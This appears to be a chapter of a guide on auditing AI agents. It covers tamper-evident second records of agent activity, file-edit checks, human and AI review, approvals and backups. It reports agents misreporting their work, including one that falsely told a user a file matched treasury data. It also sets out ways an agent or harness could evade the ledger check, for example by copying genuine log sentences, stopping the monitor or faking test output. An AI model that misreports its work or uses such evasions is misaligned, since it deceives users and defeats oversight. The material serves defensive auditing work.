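The check raised no false alarms in 84 logs, but false alarms may still occur. If the logs were independent of one another, a true rate of 3.5% would still produce none in 84 about one time in twenty. The uncertainty is somewhat larger here because all the logs come from the same fourteen tasks. The check doesn't accept everything, though, since it flagged all 199 unaltered logs that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different task.

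The figure of 52 out of 56 includes 5 omissions that the researchers counted only after decoding opencode's database. The scoring program they had chosen in advance couldn't read that database properly and counted only 3 of the 8 omissions, which would have made the total 47. The comparison also reported omissions in 6 unaltered cline logs, because cline stores long files in shortened form.

#### An attacker who knows the rules

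The researchers also gave a DeepSeek model the rules, the exemptions and the contents of the ledger, and asked it to add an invented entry to each of 100 logs without being detected. It wrote new text in 65 attempts, and the comparison detected all of these. In the other 35, it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, and the comparison detected none of these.

These copies went undetected because step 3 checks only whether a text occurs somewhere in the ledger. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent truthfully writes "All reminders sent" early in a session. A dishonest harness could repeat that sentence later in the log, when a second batch should have gone out but didn't. A stricter version of the rule lets each ledger item account for only one log entry. After a small repair, this version caught all 50 attempts in the second round of the test, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered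 cline logs.

### False output sent to the model

A harness can also put a false tool output into both records by replacing the real output before sending it to the model. The proxy then copies the replacement.

Dai and colleagues tested this in 14 runs with mini-swe-agent. They added code that replaced the output of a failed test with a report that the test had passed, so both the log and the model received the false report. Three runs had no failed test to replace. In the other 11, the model traffic matched the log, so comparing the two would not have revealed the replacement.

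The monitor on the machine had recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. The exit code contradicted the false report in all 11 runs and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs. A second writer therefore needs to record both what happens on the machine and what the harness sends to the model.

Having a model read the ledger is a poor substitute for the mechanical comparison. In two of the 14 runs, the fault remained at the end. Claude correctly judged both as unfixed when it had only the log. When it also had the ledger, which repeated the false report, it judged both as fixed. Two runs are too few to measure how often this happens, but in the larger test the ledger didn't help models name the fault either.

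### Gaps in the second record

The comparison can miss a change to the last tool output of a run, because the harness may never send that output to the model. One of the two alterations it missed in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs changed FAILED to PASSED in such an output. The monitor has the exit code but not the text. If the bookkeeper's agent ends its session by printing a list of unpaid invoices, the harness could change an amount in the logged list without creating a mismatch.

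The comparison also doesn't check the user's requests. A dishonest harness could add a false line to the log in which the bookkeeper asks for invoice 18 to be deleted, and step 3 would skip it. The HMACs that aiAuthZ requires on users' requests could expose such a line if the harness doesn't have the user's key.

The two-way comparison covers only text that passes between harness and model. The ledger also lists processes and changed files, but the comparison doesn't match these with the log. If the agent runs a script that changes 50 invoices, the log may contain only the script's name, and the comparison won't flag the missing changes. The ledger lists all 50, but a person or another program has to look for them.

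The ledger also doesn't cover events on other machines. It can show that the agent ran a command to pay a supplier, but only the bank's records show whether the payment went through.

Finally, whoever runs the ledger may be able to rewrite it. The model provider keeps its own copy of the traffic, which can serve as a check. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved all 708 calls from the provider, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. In the later runs, the provider returned only 192 of 268 calls for cline and 234 of 316 for opencode, and those copies also matched.

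### Agents that alter their harness

The Hearsay study treats the harness as the adversary. It tested harnesses made to write false logs and logs altered afterwards, but not an agent that tampered with its own harness during a run. Applying the results to such an agent is an inference, which seems reasonable for an agent at level 2 that edits the harness's program, because the altered harness still has to send its messages through the proxy. But an agent has some options that the study didn't test.

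The agent might attack the second writer. In the earlier runs, the harnesses inherited the password for the ledger's database and could have added their own entries, though none did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the harness a separate database account and blocked every network connection except the one to the proxy. An agent with administrator rights on the same machine might still be able to stop the monitor or remove the network restriction, so the ledger and the proxy should run on another machine. If the agent works in a virtual machine, the monitor can run on the host.

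The agent also decides what the model's text contains. If it writes that it ran a backup when it didn't, the harness and the proxy will both record that sentence correctly. Their records will match because both show only that the model made the claim. An auditor would have to check the list of processes to find out that no backup program ran.

The agent could also produce false tool output, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident. For example, it could replace the test program with one that prints a passing result and returns the exit code for success, so that the output and the exit code agree. The ledger would record the change to the test program's file, but the study's checks don't cover this. A file integrity check that includes the test program would detect the change.

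### Logging duties and draft standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a July 2026 amendment sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the law lists, such as recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that sorts invoices for a small business probably isn't high-risk under these rules.

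The article requires records, but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. As of September 2026, a more detailed international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a draft about managing agents' identities, known as AIMS. IDPro's *Assembly Required* explains that its originators wanted to combine existing standards, because they saw little need for new ones. The draft states that audit records must be tamper-evident. In an earlier version from June, Kasselman (2026) lists what each record must contain at a minimum:

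- the agent's identity and the person or system it acts for;
- the resource and the requested action;
- the decision to allow or refuse the action;
- the time and an identifier that links related entries;
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision;
- any later withdrawal of permission, with the reason.

The list doesn't include an action's details, such as the recipient of an email, and it doesn't require a second writer. Kasselman recommends linking events from agents, tools and services to detect misuse, and an auditor who did this might notice a missing entry. But a log can meet the tamper-evidence requirement even if it lists only three of the four emails an agent sent. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

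Individuals have submitted other drafts to the IETF, which doesn't mean that the organisation supports them. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common log format with hash chains and optional signatures, intended partly to meet the EU's logging duty. This would make logs easier to compare, but it wouldn't reveal missing events. Another draft would require omissions to be detectable and somebody independent of the agent's operator to keep the evidence. A further draft proposes that several systems involved in an agent's work each create audit records.

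*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that operators name a second writer for every kind of important action and regularly compare the two records. The bookkeeper could use her mail provider for reminders, her bank for payments and a monitor outside the agent's control for changes to invoices. Each record would need to distinguish the agent's actions from hers. Otherwise, a mismatch would leave her with the same question as the fourth email.

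## Changes the agent is permitted to make

A second record can show what an agent did to a file, but not whether the change was right. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her agent to give all the dates in a spreadsheet of unpaid invoices the same format and sort the rows by due date. The agent does both, but while rewriting the table it also changes the amount of invoice 18 from 1,200 to 2,100.

None of the protections described so far stops this. File permissions, encryption and a service that signs every new version all allow the edit because the agent is permitted to make it. A list of file hashes shows only that the spreadsheet changed, which the bookkeeper expected. Comparing the harness's log with the second record shows no discrepancy.

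A person or a program has to examine the contents of the change to catch the wrong amount. The bookkeeper can then undo the change only with an older copy that the agent couldn't alter.

### How often models damage files

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on editing tasks in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. Each task had an inverse that undid it. In one, a model split a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order in a new session. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct solution for each task. Each run had ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody checked the files in between.

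A separate program for each field breaks a document into its parts and scores how similar two versions are. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score considerably, but reordering the ingredients doesn't affect it. The table shows the results for the three best models.

| Model | Similarity after 2 edits | Similarity after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
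| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |

The average loss of similarity was 25% for these three models and 50% for all 19. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* mistakenly treats the 25% as a frequency, reporting that the best models corrupted data about a quarter of the time.

Large losses, meaning drops of at least ten percentage points in one round trip, caused about 80% of the total damage, while many other round trips left the document almost intact. Somebody who checks one edit in ten could easily miss the one that did the damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice because nothing is missing.

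The four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools in a simple harness lost another 6 percentage points on average, partly because they often rewrote whole files when they could have changed single lines. Longer documents were also damaged more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

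Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test. It says that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their own work and using specialised tools, and that Python files lost less than 1% on average. The models are also improving quickly. After 20 edits, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5%.

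Commercial agents still make unrequested changes, even in single tasks. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested three of them on 170 tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. On medium-difficulty tasks, Codex made all the requested changes in 49 outputs, but 5 of these failed a check on something that should have stayed the same. WorkBuddy made all the requested changes in 45 outputs, and 8 of these failed such a check. Some of the failures may be harmless, because the checks were strict and nobody had compared their results with human judgement.

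*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate in Word documents. The researchers asked agents to correct the formatting of one object, such as a table or a header. When the agents had to infer the right formatting from the rest of the document, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 left everything else the researchers compared unchanged in 89.6% of cases.

### Working on a copy

The bookkeeper can keep such errors out of her accounts by having the agent edit a copy:

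1. A program outside the agent's control copies the spreadsheet into a working folder and records the original's hash.
2. The agent edits the copy. It has no permission to write to the original.
3. The program compares the copy with the original and tests it against a set of rules.
4. The bookkeeper, or another program, accepts or rejects the changes.
5. The program checks that the original still has the recorded hash and replaces it with the copy.

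The check in step 5 matters because the bookkeeper may have entered a payment in the original while the agent was working, and replacing the file would erase that payment. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes an agent-building framework with a similar check in its editing tool. If a file's hash has changed since the agent last read it, the tool returns an error with an instruction to read the file again.

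The program can also merge the two versions by applying the agent's edits to the current original, but it must find where each edit belongs. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. When the edits gave line numbers and the text had moved by one line, 99.1% of the files were silently corrupted. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced caused no silent damage in this comparison. For the spreadsheet, "change the due date of invoice 18" is therefore safer than "change cell D19", because sorting moves the rows.

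Working on a copy delays changes to the file itself, but not the agent's other actions. If the agent emails payment reminders based on its copy, any wrong amounts reach customers before anyone has checked them. The agent should send reminders only after the merge, using the accepted file. The arrangement also requires the agent to be at level 1 or run under its own account.

### Rules for what must stay the same

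A program can test the copy against rules before anyone reads it. Suppose the spreadsheet lists four invoices for 850, 1,200, 2,400 and 550, which total 5,000. The clean-up should change only the order of the rows and the format of the dates, so the program can check that the copy still has four rows, the same amounts and a total of 5,000.

| Change by the agent | Row count | Total | Amounts compared by invoice number |
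|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 becomes 2,100 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 1,200 becomes 2,100 and 2,400 becomes 1,500 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The invoice for 1,200 disappears | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, becomes 4 March 2026 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Comparing the amounts by invoice number works best because it checks each protected value separately, while errors can cancel out in a total. None of the three rules catches the wrong date, because the agent was supposed to edit that column. A fourth rule could convert the old and new dates to the same format and compare them, but whoever writes it must know which date format the original used.

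Other simple checks are even weaker. A data scientist quoted in IT Brew recommends counting the words in documents that shouldn't change. This would reveal a missing paragraph but not a change from 1,200 to 2,100, because each number counts as one word.

In their benchmark, Wu and Wu divide the rules for a task into those for required changes and those for protected content. If W₀ is the original file and W the edited one, every required change t must be present in W, and every protected property q must satisfy

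q(W) ≡ q(W₀),

where ≡ means "equal for the purposes of this task". A rule for amounts might treat 1200 and 1,200.00 as equal, while a rule for formatting might not.

Protected properties should include formulas as well as the values they produce. WorkBuddy's operator reported that in one task the agent had replaced a formula for an average with the number the formula produced at the time. The number was correct, but it would not have updated when the data changed. A rule can detect this by changing a figure in a test copy and checking whether the result changes.

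The rules also need testing. For each of their 50 easiest tasks, Wu and Wu prepared a correct solution and a version of it with an unrelated change added. Their rules accepted all 50 correct solutions and rejected all 50 altered versions, but later rejected a chart because Codex had entered the exact value, 20.075477 million, where the reference solution used 20.0755 million. Too many rejections like this would lead the bookkeeper to ignore the rules or let the agent relax them. The rules should therefore be stored where the agent can't edit them, and the program should take the old values from the original, not from the agent's copy.

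### Reviewing the difference

Some errors, such as a plausible but wrong new address, break no rule, so someone has to look for them in a list of differences between the original and the copy. A standard program can produce this list line by line for plain text. An Excel or Word file is a compressed archive of several files, so the bookkeeper needs a program that compares cells or paragraphs.

How the agent divides its work affects how easy the list of changes is to read. If it sorts and edits 200 invoices in a single step, a comparison by row number may show all 200 rows as changed. The bookkeeper can have the agent sort in a separate step, which a rule can check completely. Or she can compare the versions by invoice number, so that invoices that only moved aren't listed.

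#### What reviewers miss

Few studies have measured how well people catch unrequested changes in documents that an agent has edited, so most of the evidence comes from similar tasks. In those tasks, reviewers usually miss more than half of the errors. In the Hearsay study, people recognised only 37% of altered logs. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) reports an even lower rate for financial documents, with only 14 of 132 judgements raising a concern that matched an actual alteration. The bookkeeper should do better if she has the original and a list of the differences.

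Larger errors are easier to notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Training seems to help only a little. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises a trial in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in a scientific paper, and short training improved this only modestly.

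Reviewers may not realise how much they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced errors without visible signs of failure. Participants who missed errors were often highly confident, in some cases because they ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the error. A better display doesn't necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully.

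Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests (changes to a software project proposed for approval) that edited instruction files for coding agents. More than 70% received no substantive review, although one edit to such a file can affect an agent's behaviour throughout the project.

Skipping the review can even be reasonable when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works this out for a short report on a company's finances. Looking up one figure takes 3 minutes, checking the whole report takes nine lookups, and a missed error costs 10 hours. A full check then pays off only if more than

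27 / 600 = 4.5%

of the reports contain an error. But the bookkeeper can't know how often her agent makes mistakes unless she fully checks at least a random sample of its work.

#### Language models as reviewers

A language model doesn't get tired, but it needs something to compare the file with. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed reports with planted errors and could look up only a limited number of figures. It caught none of the errors without lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A model that reviews the bookkeeper's spreadsheet should therefore have the original as well as the edited copy.

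How well AI reviewers catch problems varies greatly with the task. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, though Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Yang and colleagues had Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code review changes to instruction files, and they found only 1.3 to 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. The human reviewers' concerns often involved questions such as whether an instruction was necessary or still up to date.

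Several models together can find more errors than a single model can. Litvak's systems together caught 93 errors and missed seven, all of them deletions. But adding models helps less than you might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

#### Summaries written by the agent

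To save time, the bookkeeper may read only the agent's summary of its changes. If the agent changed the amount by accident, the summary probably omits the change, because the agent hasn't detected the mistake.

Studies of pull requests disagree about how reliable agents' summaries of their changes are. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents may produce misleading explanations on a large scale. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents describe single steps well but are worse than people at summarising a whole set of changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match their edits, averaging 0.94 on one similarity measure, compared with 0.93 for people.

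But a high average similarity is weak evidence that the agent reported every figure it changed. The description "Standardised the dates and sorted the rows" covers nearly everything the agent did to the spreadsheet and would probably score well, even though it leaves out the changed amount.

A summary can also be accurate about the edit and wrong about the reason for it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents react to false claims that their correct work contains an error. In one task, a user pasted a line saying that the approved dollar-to-euro exchange rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol had another agent change the rate, checked that nothing else in the file had changed, and told the user that the file now matched the current treasury data, although the approved rate was still 0.92. A reviewer reading the list of differences would have had to look up the approved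 rate to catch the error.

Spelling out the terms of a task can make an agent's work easier to review. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) compared requests that did this with ordinary ones in 64 test runs. Agents given explicit terms supplied better evidence of what they had done, but their runs took 38% longer. No people reviewed the results, so it is unclear whether the better evidence would help reviewers find more errors.

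### Approving the exact change

Even a perfect review doesn't help if the agent can alter the copy afterwards. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a version in which invoice 18 is still for 1,200, and the agent then changes the amount to 2,100. If the merge program checks only that she approved the clean-up, it will accept the altered version.

An approval can prevent this by naming four things:

- the path of the file;
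- the hash of the original;
- the hash of the edited copy;
- the time when the approval expires.

Before merging, the program moves the copy to a place where the agent can't write and then computes both hashes itself. If it computed the hashes first, the agent could change the copy between the hash check and the merge. The version with 2,100 has a different hash from the one the bookkeeper approved, so the program rejects it. The program must also use these two files to create the list of differences that the bookkeeper reads, because a list supplied by the agent might leave out the changed amount.

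Including the original file's hash in an approval also makes the approval harder to reuse. After the merge, the file has a different hash, so the old approval no longer matches. It would match again if somebody restored the old version, so the approval needs an expiry time or a number that the program accepts only once.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies the same idea to email attachments. In its hypothetical firm, before the agent sends the email, a person has to give an approval that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A separate authorization server records the approval, and the mail gateway computes the hash of the attachment it delivers. An auditor can then check that the firm sent exactly what the person approved.

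For another email in the example, the agent's log shows only that the user confirmed it in the chat window. That entry doesn't count as approval, because the agent's own interface wrote it. For the same reason, the bookkeeper should approve changes on a page or device that the agent can't operate, rather than by typing "go ahead" in the agent's chat.

The paper recommends letting people approve a defined batch at once, because they may stop reading if they have to confirm each action separately. An approval for a batch of invoices can list the hash of each file. But the paper notes that no approval shows what the person understood. If the bookkeeper overlooks the 2,100 in the list of differences and approves the wrong version, the program will merge it.

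### Snapshots and backups

When an error gets through, the bookkeeper needs a copy from before the change. A snapshot preserves the state of a folder or disk at one moment, often on the same storage system. A backup is a copy stored elsewhere, so it also survives the loss of that system.

Both must be under an account or key that the agent can't use, unlike the backups that PocketOS lost along with its database. As with a log server, the key on the bookkeeper's laptop should only permit adding new copies. A waiting period before copies are deleted gives her time to notice if somebody obtains the login that can delete them.

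The number of days that snapshots last limits how late she can notice an error. Suppose the system takes a snapshot every night at 2 a.m. and deletes it after seven days. On Monday at 10 a.m., which counts as day 1, the agent changes the amount of invoice 18. At noon that day, the system holds seven snapshots, all with the correct amount. Each night it adds one with the wrong amount and deletes the oldest correct one, so at noon on day n the number of correct snapshots left is

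8 − n.

On Sunday, day 7, one snapshot with the correct amount is left. The system deletes it at 2 a.m. on Monday. If the bookkeeper notices the error later on Monday, day 8, all seven remaining snapshots contain the wrong amount, 2,100. The correct amount may still be in the customer's order or an old email, but no clean copy of the spreadsheet exists.

The bookkeeper should therefore keep copies for longer than an error can go unnoticed. If she compares her books with the bank statement once a month, seven days is too short. Keeping nightly snapshots for a week and one copy from each month for a year takes only 19 copies, but the latest clean copy may be several weeks old.

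A backup system should delete old copies of a file by age rather than by number. Some programs save a new version every time a file changes and keep only a fixed number of the most recent ones. If the limit is seven, an agent that saves the file seven more times after its mistake removes every correct version, possibly within a minute.

Restoring the spreadsheet from an old copy would also undo every correct change made since, including new invoices and payments. If the bookkeeper knows which figure is wrong, she can look it up in the old copy and correct only that. If she knows only that the agent made errors somewhere, she has to compare the two versions and decide for each difference which one is right.
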